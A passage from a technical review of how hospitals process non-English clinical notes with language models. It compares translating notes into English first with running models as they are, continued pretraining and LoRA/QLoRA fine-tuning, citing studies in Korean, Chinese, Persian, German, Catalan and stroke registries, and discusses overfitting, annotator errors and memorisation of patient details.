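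Drug names, by contrast, were easier to find in English, because Polish changes their endings according to grammar and English doesn't. The score rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for Llama and from 0.61 to 0.74 for Gemma 7B, both small, old models. The researchers had checked 210 of the translations by hand and rated them very high quality, so judging overall quality evidently doesn't catch a missing feminine ending.

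A translator may also correct errors in the note. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a model translating Romanian psychiatric notes silently corrected incomplete test names, such as "MDRS" for MADRS, a depression scale. The correction was probably right, but a reader of the English would not know the original was unclear. The researchers noticed because they translated the text back into Romanian and compared test names and scores with the original. This check needs no bilingual clinician, though it will miss any error that the return translation undoes.

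Souza and colleagues told their translator to keep numbers, drug names and abbreviations intact and to add or remove nothing. That prevents wrong guesses about what abbreviations mean, but it would leave "DT2" in the English version of the French note, and a model trained on American notes is more likely to recognize "T2DM". Expanding abbreviations before translating would avoid this problem, but risks expanding them wrongly.

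### Carrying the results back

A hospital that wants doctors to see the words behind an entry has to map them back to the original note, because every earlier step shifts their position. In the French example, "Metformine suspendue" starts at character 49 of the original and at character 42 after NOM replaces the name. This mapping is unnecessary when the output is only a yes-or-no answer.

*Cross-Lingual Clinical Annotation Projection as Constrained Text Generation* (2026) describes a way to transfer labels between versions of a clinical text in different languages. A language model marks the matching phrases, then ordinary code checks that the model has not altered the text and works out the character positions. The researchers consider this code essential because a generative model can change a word while copying it. Of the six languages, Dutch was the hardest.

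Translating the extracted phrases back into the original language is simpler but less exact. When Mouheb and colleagues did this for the locations of strokes and small bleeds, similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.95 to between 0.91 and 0.93, mainly because the back-translated Dutch used different terms from the radiologists'.

### Korean psychiatric notes

The best case for translating first comes from Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*. They used 200 real interview notes that psychiatry residents had written in the emergency department of a Korean university hospital, 50 each for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. The model was a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had fine-tuned for conversation in Korean and other languages. It translated each note into English, then listed five clues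 and chose the two most likely of the four diagnoses, once from the Korean note and once from the English translation. The correct answer was the diagnosis that a professor had confirmed, which was in a part of the note the model did not receive.

| | From Korean | From English |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 59% | 74.5% |
| Right diagnosis among the first two | 90% | 89.5% |
| Clues that were invented | 30.2% | 13.4% |
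| Clues relevant to the likely diagnoses | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| Notes given bipolar disorder as first diagnosis | 119 of 200 | 45 of 200 |

The last row, summed from the paper's table of diagnoses, explains much of the rest. With Korean input, the model chose bipolar disorder for well over half the patients, so it correctly diagnosed 47 of the 50 who had it but only 17 of the 50 with anxiety. With English input, it correctly diagnosed 34 of the patients with bipolar disorder and 32 of those with anxiety. Translation made the model worse at recognising bipolar disorder and much better at recognising the other three conditions. The top-two scores were equal because, with Korean input, the correct diagnosis was often the model's second choice after a mistaken "bipolar".

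The researchers tested the 15.5-point gain as if the Korean and English notes came from different patients, and they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. McNemar's paired test needs the number of notes on which the model was right in only one language. The paper does not report that number, but it can be at most 133, because the model was wrong on 82 notes in Korean and 51 in English. The model was right on 31 more notes in English than in Korean, so even with the maximum of 133, the test statistic is 31² / 133, or 7.2, and the gain is still statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.007.

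The evidence on invented clues is also convincing, because the team checked the clues against the source and penalized the English version for translation mistakes. When the model translated "mother" as "grandmother" and then listed the grandmother as a clue, that counted as an invention. Kim and colleagues found about two translation errors per 250 words and judged that none would have changed the diagnosis. Accuracy was not reliably lower on notes with more errors.

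It is much less clear how far the result applies to other models. This seven-billion-parameter model invented three clues in ten, so it reads Korean poorly, and any hospital choosing a model in late 2026 has far better ones available. The model also answered 53 of 115 psychiatry exam questions correctly in English and 37 in Korean, so its weakness in Korean was not confined to notes.

### Chinese radiology histories

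In August 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues published the opposite result in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They collected 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital, each with a clinical history in Chinese, typically about 76 words long. DeepSeek-V3 translated the histories into English, and ten models gave five ranked diagnoses for each version.

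Two radiologists scored the answers. A diagnosis earned 1 point for the right class of disease, 2 if it also gave the location or the cause, and 3 if it gave both. Those points were multiplied by 1.0 if the diagnosis was listed first, 0.8 if second, and so on down to 0.2 if fifth. The answer's score was the highest of these products.

All ten models scored lower on the English version, nine of them significantly after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's o3 fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40. GPT-4o lost 0.10, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 0.18, and MedGemma 4B, which Google trained on English medical text, lost 0.19. Only Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which lost 0.03, may have been unaffected. The original scores match those the models got from the history without images, which is why they are so low.

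Wu and colleagues attribute the lower English scores to information lost in translation. They also conclude that Chinese input does not lower scores, but this does not follow. If a model lost 0.05 points from reading Chinese and 0.15 from flaws in the translation, it would still score 0.10 lower in English. The experiment does show that translating these histories with this translator lowered scores, which is what a hospital deciding whether to translate needs to know. The paper reports no human check of the translations. The radiologists could also see each history as they graded, so they knew which version they were scoring.

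### Why the two results differ

Model strength may explain at least part of the difference between the Korean and Chinese results. A model that reads Chinese well has little to gain from English and can only lose whatever the translator drops, while the Korean model had much to gain. The Polish comparison of diagnoses fits this explanation, since Llama 3.3 scored a fifth lower in Polish and GPT-5 scored no lower. But MedGemma 4B is smaller than the Korean model, and it lost as much as o3. Strength therefore can't be the full explanation unless even small models now read Chinese better than the old Mistral read Korean, which is possible because Chinese has far more training text.

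Translation quality doesn't explain why the Chinese histories gained less from translation than the Korean notes. DeepSeek-V3, which translated the Chinese histories, is a much stronger model than the one that translated the Korean notes.

I find the difference in tasks more persuasive. The Korean model had to choose one of four broad diagnoses from a long account, and a patient's depression can still be recognized if the translation turns their mother into a grandmother. The radiology models had to name a disease, its site and its cause from a few lines, so one imprecisely translated phrase can lower the score. Translation may even have made the Korean model's choice easier, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the translator may have replaced idioms with more explicit, conventional English. They also note that this could lose meaning, as with *hwabyung*, a Korean condition of suppressed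 anger with chest tightness and rising heat, which has no real English equivalent.

This explanation is untested. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same models the same notes in both languages, once with four diagnoses to choose from and once with none, and by having a bilingual clinician correct half of the translations.

### Persian phone calls

In *Small Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Information Extraction in Low-Resource Languages*, Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Yousefian and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,221 transcripts of calls to an Iranian palliative care centre for cancer patients. These transcripts are closer to patient messages than to clinical notes. The models had to detect whether each call mentioned any of 13 things, such as pain, fever or a request for a doctor's visit.

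Only the multilingual model Aya-expanse-8B did the task in both languages, and it translated the calls itself. Its median F1 was 0.855 in English and 0.842 in Persian. In English it found slightly more of the true items (90.1% against 89.3%), but a smaller share of the items it marked were correct (62.5% against 67.2%). It scored higher in Persian on 7 of the 13 items, including pain, fever and psychological complaints. About two-thirds of the total gain from English came from one item, worries about insurance and treatment costs, where F1 rose from 0.67 in Persian to 0.87 in English.

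Even this small advantage may not come from translation. The researchers paired Persian calls with Persian instructions and translated calls with English instructions. The model failed to give a usable answer more often in Persian, typically for 38 calls per item compared with 28 in English, and the researchers counted each failure as a "no". Testing Persian calls with English instructions would have shown how much of the gain came from the format of the answers.

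The stronger argument for translating first is that it lets a hospital use a model it would not trust in Persian. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.899 on the translated calls, better than Aya in either language. But Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues didn't run Qwen on the Persian originals, so it's unclear whether it needed the translation.

### German heart failure notes

Some hospitals translate notes because the tool they want exists only in English. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of coded clinical terms, has no complete German version. In *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026) therefore translated discharge summaries for 846 patients in Aachen, after expanding the abbreviations and cutting the text into chunks. They then linked the English phrases to SNOMED CT codes. A simple classifier used the codes and structured data, such as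 laboratory results, to classify each patient as having one of three types of heart failure or none.

The pipeline's F1 was 65.3%, the same as that of medBERT.de, a German encoder that the team fine-tuned on the original notes and combined with the same structured data. This tie is weak evidence for translation because medBERT.de accepts only 512 tokens and the summaries are up to five pages long, so the German model probably processed only the beginning of many notes. Running it over the whole text in windows would have made the comparison fairer.

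The team never evaluated the translation step. They instead cite the translation model's published BLEU score of 40.8, which comes from a competition on news articles and is weak evidence of how well the model translates discharge summaries. The model they name, wmt19-en-de, translates from English into German, so they presumably used its German-to-English counterpart and misprinted the name. They also tested the abbreviation step only on English text. Three cardiologists judged a sample of 120 of the final codes, and 74% were fully correct. This result doesn't show whether the errors in the other 26% came from the expansion, the translation or the linking.

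### When translation is worth its cost

The first condition for translating is that the model is clearly better in English on the hospital's own task. The team can check this by running the model on the original and translated versions of the same notes and comparing the results in pairs. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues similarly suggest prompting directly in Polish for models that show little sensitivity to language and trying translation for those with a large English advantage. As models get better at other languages, fewer of them will meet this condition. None of the studies here tested the strongest models of late 2026.

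Translation also suits tasks with broad answers, such as which clinic a patient needs, better than tasks that depend on exact wording. It is hard to avoid when the output must use an English-only vocabulary. In any of these cases, the hospital should keep using the original note for information lost in translation. In the Polish study, simple pattern-matching rules on the original text identified the child's sex with more than 98% accuracy, better than either language model did in Polish or English.

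The first drawback of translating notes is the risk to privacy. Sending a note to an outside translator exposes the whole text, and the rules at Lausanne barred the use of any outside service for patient data. The Korean, Persian and Dutch teams ran their translators on their own machines, the Persian team on a single graphics card. This solves the privacy problem but limits a hospital to the models it can run, and the Lausanne letters show how much those models vary.

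Translation also takes time. A model may write only a few dozen tokens to extract the drugs from a 2,000-word note, but it has to write about 2,600 more to translate the note first. On one ordinary processor, the Korean team's translation and diagnosis steps took about three hours each, presumably for all 200 notes, or roughly a minute per note for each step. That delay is acceptable for a registry that runs overnight but inconvenient in an emergency department.

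Checking the translations is probably the most work. The Dutch fix took one line in the prompt, but the team had to know that *splinterinfarcten* was a local word and that it was being mistranslated. They noticed the failure because medical students had already labelled the reports. A hospital without labels would need bilingual clinicians to compare originals with translations, and to do so again whenever it changed the translator. Those clinicians could instead spend the time labelling notes in the original language to fine-tune a local model.

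## Fine-tuning models on local notes

Fine-tuning a model on labelled notes is one of four ways to get better results without translating anything. A hospital can also run an existing open model as it is, continue a model's pretraining on the hospital's own unlabelled notes, or start from a model built for its language. Running an existing model takes the fewest resources and sometimes works well enough that the hospital doesn't need to train a model at all.

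### Running a model without training it

In the most encouraging example, *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 2,073 real pathology reports from several Hungarian cancer centres. The reports were in Hungarian, and the instructions describing each item to extract were in English. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that exactly matched a database experts had filled in by hand.

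| Sex | Year of surgery | Organ | Tumour stage | Lymph node stage | Tumour type | Tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 78.1 |

Some of the mismatches are not really mistakes. If the database entry was "adenocarcinoma" and the model gave the more specific "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma", the answer counted as wrong. Reports also often list several diameters, and the model and the experts sometimes chose different ones.

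The 95.6% figure for tumour stage covers only the 937 reports for which the database had a stage. The model also gave a stage for 713 of the other 1,136 reports. Posta and colleagues present these as information that the experts had missed, but acknowledge that they did not check them. If some of those reports contained no stage, the model made one up or inferred it, and the 95.6% leaves out those errors. The team tested only one model, and pathology reports are more regular than ward notes.

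Xu and colleagues at Lausanne got much worse results from six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, which they tested on real French records without worked examples. The models could find plain facts. The researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson in discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words, and Llama 3.1 8B reported its colour with an F1 of 0.998. But the best model's F1 was 0.35 for finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 letters, a task that requires judging whether a symptom such as diarrhoea came from the drug or from something else.

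The hospital's own encoder found identifying details far more reliably than these models. It started as CamemBERT, a French model with a small fraction of their parameters, and the hospital fine-tuned it on 3,010 of its own labelled documents. Worked examples in the prompt might have narrowed the gap, as they did for most models in BRIDGE, but seem unlikely to have closed it.

### Continued pretraining

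Few hospitals have 3,000 labelled documents, but most have many unlabelled notes. Continued pretraining uses these notes to resume the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict hidden words. For example, *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025) describes BioBERTpt as multilingual BERT further pretrained on Portuguese clinical notes and scientific abstracts.

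Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *CardioLM*, measured what further pretraining adds before fine-tuning. They continued pretraining one encoder for each of seven European languages on a total of 24.9 billion words, mostly biomedical text. About two billion words in each language other than English were machine translations of PubMed abstracts, because native text was scarce. They then fine-tuned both the adapted and original encoders on 508 published heart case reports to mark diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications.

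The extra pretraining made the encoders much better at predicting words in heart-related text, with perplexity falling by up to a factor of eight. But it changed the F1 score for exact phrases by at most 0.04, and the small gains were mainly in languages whose original encoder had learned only from general text. This is possibly because the encoders learned most of what the task required from the labelled reports, which had more than 55,000 marked phrases per language. Case reports are carefully edited, so the gain might be larger on ward notes full of local shorthand.

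Developers can also build a model for one language from the start. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) compared this approach with continued pretraining for German. They continued the pretraining of a general German encoder, trained a second model from scratch with the same vocabulary, and trained a third from scratch with a new medical vocabulary. Their models outperformed four existing German models on four of five tasks. Training from scratch worked better for highly specialised clinical text, while continued pretraining worked better for more ordinary medical writing.

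The training text for these "German clinical" models contains 1.83 billion words, of which 734 million (40%) are notes from the Boston collection MIMIC-IV, translated into German. The rest comes from journals, theses, Wikipedia and websites, so the only ward notes the models learned from are American. They may handle German medical vocabulary well but still struggle with the shorthand used in German hospitals.

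### Which kind of model has won

*Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models built for one language do best. It reviews 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024, 70 of which used notes in languages other than English. The review gives this share as 40%, but 70 of 226 is 31%, which fits its figure of 69% for English.

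Most of those 70 studies (59) relied on hand-written rules and older kinds of machine learning. Only 12 compared several families of pretrained model:

| Best model in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Built for the language, with medical text | 4 |
| Built for the language, general text | 4 |
| Pretrained in English, then on the target language | 2 |
| Medical, not built for the language | 1 |
| Multilingual | 1 |

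Models built for the language performed better in 8 of the 12 comparisons. That is a small sample, and the count doesn't show whether the margin was half a point or ten. The review also ends just as large generative models arrived. Current multilingual models were trained on far more German or Spanish text than the encoders in these studies, so the result is a good reason to test a local-language encoder against other models, but a weak reason to choose one without testing.

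### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning a small encoder takes little compute, but most hospitals lack the computing resources to fully fine-tune a generative model with billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning these larger models feasible by training far fewer parameters.

A model's layers consist largely of matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its representation of each token. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

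W + (α/r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. At rank 16, A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of W. The developer also chooses α, which scales the change BA. With α = 32 and r = 16, the software doubles BA before adding it to W.

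A tiny case shows what the method gives up. Suppose W has three rows and three columns and the rank is 1. B is then a single column, say (1, 0, 2), and A a single row, say (3, 1, 0). Their product is:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

Six trained numbers determine all nine entries of the change, so every row must be a multiple of (3, 1, 0). No choice of A and B could raise only the three numbers on the diagonal. A higher rank allows more varied changes but uses more memory. LoRA works when the new task needs only a fairly simple adjustment to what the model already does.

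Training starts with B set to zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the hospital can add BA to W permanently, or store A and B separately as an "adapter" and switch it on only for the task it was trained for.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

LoRA reduces the number of weights to train, but the computer still has to hold the whole original model in memory. QLoRA reduces the memory needed by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software scales the weights and rounds each one to the nearest value. The adapters keep their full precision.

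For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning takes about 64 gigabytes, before counting working memory, because the usual training method also stores a correction and two running averages for every number it trains. With QLoRA, those extra numbers are needed only for the adapters, so the whole job can fit on a single ordinary graphics card. However, rounding the weights to 4 bits loses some information, and training has to compensate for the loss.

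### Mixed Spanish and Catalan notes

*High-fidelity parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (Estupiñán-Ojeda, Sandomingo-Freire and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on real primary care notes from Catalonia. The 21,812 notes are in Spanish, Catalan or a mixture, with typos and non-standard abbreviations. One Catalan note quotes the patient in Spanish, "me encuentro bien ahora" ("I feel fine now"). Three experts marked about 16,000 diagnoses and gave each a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The models had to find the exact phrase naming each diagnosis and assign the right code.

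Full fine-tuning of multilingual BERT had the best F1, 63.0. QLoRA came within a point of it at rank 256, but lower ranks did much worse:

| Method | Numbers trained | Memory | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 199.6 million | 4.0 GB | 63.0 |
| QLoRA, rank 256 | 64.8 million | 2.6 GB | 62.2 |
| QLoRA, rank 128 | 43.5 million | 2.3 GB | 59.4 |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 32.9 million | 2.2 GB | 56.3 |
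| QLoRA, rank 32 | 27.6 million | 2.2 GB | 52.8 |

Rank 256 is not very low for a model this small. Many of BERT's matrices are 768 by 768, so a rank-256 adapter for one of them has two-thirds as many parameters as the matrix itself. Halving the rank cuts the number of trained parameters by less than half, because about 22 million of them are outside the adapters, probably in the layer that selects from the thousands of codes.

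The practical benefit was modest too. Estupiñán-Ojeda and colleagues recommend QLoRA for clinics with limited hardware, but almost any graphics card can hold 4 gigabytes, and QLoRA took 765 minutes to train, compared with 604 for full fine-tuning. With the other three encoders, QLoRA scored 0.7 to 6.6 points lower. QLoRA makes much more sense for models with billions of parameters, which this study did not include.

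A larger effect came from training on both languages together. The table gives the F1 of multilingual BERT in each language.

| Method | Tested on | Trained on both languages | Trained on that language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Catalan | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | Spanish | 61.5 | 54.6 |
| QLoRA | Catalan | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| QLoRA | Spanish | 61.5 | 51.9 |

The researchers credit the similarity of Catalan and Spanish. That probably helps, but combining the notes also roughly doubled the training data, and a code that is rare in the Catalan notes may be common in the Spanish ones. Training on half of the combined notes would have shown how much each factor contributed.

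QLoRA's score of 36.7 on Catalan alone looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method, since QLoRA did no worse than full fine-tuning with the Spanish-Catalan encoder RoBERTa (55.8 against 54.5). The scaling factor α/r was 8, which is high and may have made training unstable. A hospital that tried only one model and one setting could have concluded either that QLoRA does not work or that it works perfectly.

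All the scores may be somewhat too high, because the notes came from only 320 patients, an average of 68 each, and the researchers do not report splitting the notes by patient.

### Stroke summaries in six languages

Joint training had the opposite effect in the largest of these studies to use real notes from several countries. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026) wanted to help clinicians fill in an international stroke registry form with 238 possible questions. They used 1,596 discharge summaries with names and other details replaced: 376 in Polish, 311 in English, 303 in Greek, 293 in Romanian, 286 in Bulgarian and 27 in Spanish. The Spanish summaries were too few for training, so they served only as an extra test.

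Clinicians filled in the form for each summary and marked the words that supported each answer. For 115,203 of the 181,204 answers (64%), there were no such words. These answers were either defaults, such as "no" for a treatment that nobody mentioned, or something the clinician inferred from the rest of the summary.

An encoder first reads the summary in overlapping pieces of 256 tokens and marks the evidence for a question. Each time the encoder finds a passage, the software hides that passage and runs the encoder again, until the encoder finds nothing more. A generative model then chooses the form's answer using only this evidence. A clinician can check the answer quickly because the supporting words are on the screen.

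The researchers trained the encoder on summaries in the test language, in all five main languages, or in the four main languages other than the test language. The table shows results for the best encoder, mmBERT, on 60 test summaries per language. The encoder scored 100 on a question without evidence if it correctly found none. The last row shows the percentage of questions without evidence in the whole collection.

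| Training summaries | Bulgarian | Greek | English | Polish | Romanian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 90.5 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| All five languages | 87.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Other four languages only | 66.8 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| *Questions without evidence* | *65.8* | *52.3* | *63.8* | *68.7* | *63.6* | *62.8* |

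Separate models for each language did better than a shared model in every column. The same was true of the other two encoders, except for XLM-R in English. Adding machine-translated copies of the summaries to the training data helped some of the weaker set-ups, particularly where summaries in the test language were scarce, but generally made the best single-language models worse.

The encoders trained without the test language (third row) scored 63, almost exactly what an encoder would score by answering "no evidence" to every question, which is about the score in the last row. They must have found almost no evidence. Lanz and colleagues correctly report that accuracy "drops substantially" in a new language, but for this step the system was close to useless there.

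The second step was much more robust. Given the correct evidence, the best generative model, Med42 8B with LoRA, filled in 95.1% of answers correctly when trained on one language, 94.8% when trained on all languages, and 89.4% when trained only on the other languages. In the single-language setting, Med42 and its general-purpose base model, Llama 3 8B, differed by 0.1 percentage points, so the medical training added almost nothing. Models half the size did nearly as well. Without fine-tuning, models given 20 examples in the prompt reached up to 90%.

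### What the 88% consists of

Using both steps and no human help, the system filled in 88.5% of the answers correctly. The researchers compared it with gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's much larger open model, which read the whole summary and had no task-specific training or examples.

| Questions | System | Bulgarian | Greek | English | Polish | Romanian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With evidence | Fine-tuned | 85.3 | 88.4 | 72.3 | 64.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
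| With evidence | gpt-oss-120B | 76.2 | 83.6 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| Without evidence | Fine-tuned | 91.0 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Without evidence | gpt-oss-120B | 77.8 | 89.3 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 81.1 |

On questions that depend on information about the patient in the summary, fine-tuning gained only two points on average, and in Polish gpt-oss-120B scored eight points higher without it. Most of the advantage came from questions that the summary had no evidence to answer. For these, the fine-tuned system had learned which defaults local clinicians enter, while gpt-oss-120B had not been given them. Knowing the defaults is useful to a registry, but listing them in the prompt might have supplied much of that knowledge without fine-tuning.

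### Language or reporting practices

Lanz and colleagues conclude that reporting practices and the make-up of the data affected performance more than language itself. Their tables support part of this. When trained on one language, all three encoders scored lowest on English and highest on Bulgarian or Greek, even though English probably has the most pretraining text of the five languages. The amount of pretraining text therefore can't explain the ranking.

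The summaries also differed in what they recorded and how. English summaries gave the patient's date of birth but not their age, so the system had to calculate it using the admission date. Bulgarian summaries used a different coma scale from the rest, and almost every language used a different date format.

The tables can't separate the effect of local practice from that of language, because each language came with its own country's habits and its own annotators. When a model trained on Greek, English, Polish and Romanian summaries fails on Bulgarian ones, both practice and language have changed. Translated data could have separated them. The researchers argue that translating a country's own summaries into other languages did not hurt performance, whereas adding other countries' summaries did. That fits their view that language hardly matters, but it fits less well with their remark that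 translated data generally lowered the best models' scores. Translating foreign summaries into the test language also helped where local ones were scarce, which should not have happened if language hardly mattered.

Comparing studies gives stronger support. Joint training helped with the Spanish and Catalan notes, which came from one health system and were labelled by the same experts. It also helped in the study by Danu and colleagues, where one encoder trained on all seven languages beat the best single-language encoder by up to 0.13 in F1. The joint encoder was also larger, so not all of that gain came from the extra languages. The data in that study were Spanish case reports and their translations into six other languages, all labelled under the same rules. Joint training hurt only in the stroke study, where the habits changed along with the language.

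The claim is probably right for fine-tuning, though the stroke data alone don't prove it. Comparing hospitals that share a language but not their habits would test it directly, and Lanz and colleagues suggest this for future work. Until then, a hospital should be more willing to pool its notes with a neighbour that writes in another language but labels the same way than with a distant hospital that shares only its language.

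### Too little data

A Finnish study illustrates how little a handful of examples can show about the effects of fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and Lukkarinen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven Finnish consultations that students had acted out. They trained on six consultations and tested on the seventh, repeating this until each had been used for testing. Each round had only 18 training steps, and the software cut every record off at 512 tokens.

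The average BLEU was 0.12 and the average ROUGE-L 0.50. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can be effective, citing a BERTScore of 0.82. BERTScore compares the meaning of texts using a model's representations, but it is often high for any two texts on the same subject. They also acknowledge that they never tested Llama without fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training improved the model, made it worse or had no effect.

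Seven notes are far too few for fine-tuning, but thousands aren't necessary. In the Pakistani study, the encoders recovered most of what they had lost after training on about 120 labelled notes, and the stroke encoders learned from roughly 200 to 290 summaries per language. Those summaries were long, with more than a hundred labelled questions each on average, so the number of labelled items matters as well as the number of notes.

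### What each option needs

The table shows what the teams used and what they gained. The gains come from different tasks, so they indicate only roughly how much fine-tuning helps.

| Option | Data | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open model as it is | Labelled notes for testing only | Hungary: data-centre cards, about 50 minutes for 2,073 reports. Lausanne: three older 24 GB cards | Hungary: 78% to 99.5% correct. Lausanne: F1 of 0.34 for identifying details |
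| Continue pretraining | Danu and colleagues: 0.9 to 5.5 billion words per language | 32 high-end processors for most languages; one workstation card for the Dutch hospital's own records | At most 0.04 in F1 |
| Build a model for one language | He and colleagues: 1.8 billion words | A computing cluster | Ahead of older German models on four of five tasks |
| Fine-tune an encoder | Roughly 200 to 3,000 labelled documents | Danu and colleagues: one consumer card, or an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory | Stroke: 63 to 85 for finding evidence |
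| Fine-tune a generative model with LoRA | Stroke: roughly 200 to 290 labelled summaries per language | Finland: one data-centre card | Stroke: up to 90% with examples in the prompt, 95% after training |

Continued pretraining gives the least gain for its cost, at least for marking phrases. Labelling is the main cost of the methods in the last two rows, and a hospital has to label some notes anyway to test whatever it buys. It therefore makes sense to start with a labelled test set and a model that has had no local training, add a description of the local rules and some examples to the prompt, and fine-tune only if the remaining errors are too serious.

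For finding phrases in notes, a small encoder may be a better choice than a large model that performs equally well, because it runs on cheap machines and returns the exact words of the note. In the stroke study, the encoders had up to 307 million parameters, compared with 4 billion for the smallest generative model with medical training. Lanz and colleagues estimate from preliminary measurements that their system cuts clinicians' work on the form by about a quarter.

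### Overfitting to one hospital

A model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes learns that hospital's habits, including ones that no other hospital shares. Few researchers test how much this affects performance elsewhere. In the cancer review, 71% of the studies used notes from a single institution, none used notes from more than one country, and the median training set had 838 documents. Only 9% tested their system on outside data. Scores usually fall in such tests, as they did when the Japanese models were tested on doctors' notes instead of case reports.

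A model used only on the wards of the hospital that fine-tuned it may still get worse over time, because the hospital's notes change when it installs a new record system, merges with another hospital or takes on new junior doctors. Training on earlier notes and testing on those from the most recent months gives a more realistic estimate of performance than a random split, and repeating the test every few months would catch a decline.

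### Losing earlier skills

Training on a narrow set of texts can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Xu and colleagues may have seen an example. Two of their six models were from the Meditron3 family, made by training general models further on medical text. In the test with the purple dinosaur, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.8 and its medical version 88.7, while Phi4 scored 92.8 and its medical version 76. When asked for the names in a document, the smaller Meditron3 model answered "John Doe" every time. Xu and colleagues suspect that medical training damaged general skills and that safety training may explain the "John Doe" answers, but they tested neither idea.

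Danu and colleagues describe two ways to help a fine-tuned model keep its old skills. The first is to mix some of the model's original training text with the new text. They did this where they could get the original text, and for the Dutch model they mixed public medical text with the hospital's records. The second is to average the weights of the original and adapted models. With LoRA, the hospital can also switch the adapter off for other tasks. While the adapter is on, the model can still be worse at things the training notes did not cover, such as answering in another language or returning a well-formed table.

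### Learning local errors and prejudices

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its annotators, including their mistakes. The stroke registry required cholesterol in millimoles per litre, but most countries' summaries gave it in milligrams per decilitre, which makes the number about 39 times larger. Only 46% of the Polish annotators converted the values, and no annotators did in the other countries that used milligrams. A model trained on these labels learns to enter 200 where the correct value is 5.2. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the evaluation counts the wrong value as correct.

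Lanz and colleagues argue that random errors in a registry do little harm because they tend to cancel out in the totals. This error would not cancel out, because it always goes in the same direction. A cholesterol of 200 millimoles per litre is implausible enough for someone to notice, but a subtler habit might never come to light. If the doctors on one ward seldom recorded pain in patients who need an interpreter, a model fine-tuned on their notes to draft summaries would learn to leave pain out for those patients, and its summaries would closely match the doctors' own. Notes that call some groups "noncompliant" more readily than others would have a similar effect.

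A second annotator from the same hospital would expose some of these problems, but not habits that everyone there shares. An annotator from another hospital would be more likely to question those habits. In the stroke study, two clinicians independently labelled only ten of the summaries, and one clinician labelled each of the rest. The two agreed on 92% of the 443 questions that both answered. For another 139 questions, only one of them thought the question applied to the patient.

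### Memorising patient details

A model may memorize a sentence that appears often enough in its training text. Health notes are prone to this because doctors copy text from one note to the next. A line about a patient's rare disease and home town that appears in forty daily notes comes up forty times in each pass through the training data. A generative model trained on such notes might then complete "Mme Dubois, 68 ans" with a real patient's diagnoses. An encoder that only marks phrases is much less likely to reveal patient details in ordinary use, though someone with a copy of the model could still probe it for them.

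Danu and colleagues recommend training inside the hospital so that private records never leave it. However, sharing the model outside the hospital also shares anything it has memorised from those records. The team's own models are public, including a Dutch one they trained partly on hospital text. They describe the clinical records in their collection as anonymised, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, because even good anonymisation software misses some names, and a rare combination of illnesses can identify a person without a name.

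To measure how much a model memorises, a hospital can add notes about 50 invented patients to the training data, each patient with an invented telephone number, and repeat some of these notes as often as real notes repeat. After training, it compares the probability that the model gives each planted number with the probabilities it gives 999 random ones. A model that had memorised nothing would rank the planted number first about once in a thousand tries. If the model ranks it first for ten of the 50 patients, it has almost certainly stored details of real patients too, and the hospital should delete it or keep it only on its own machines.
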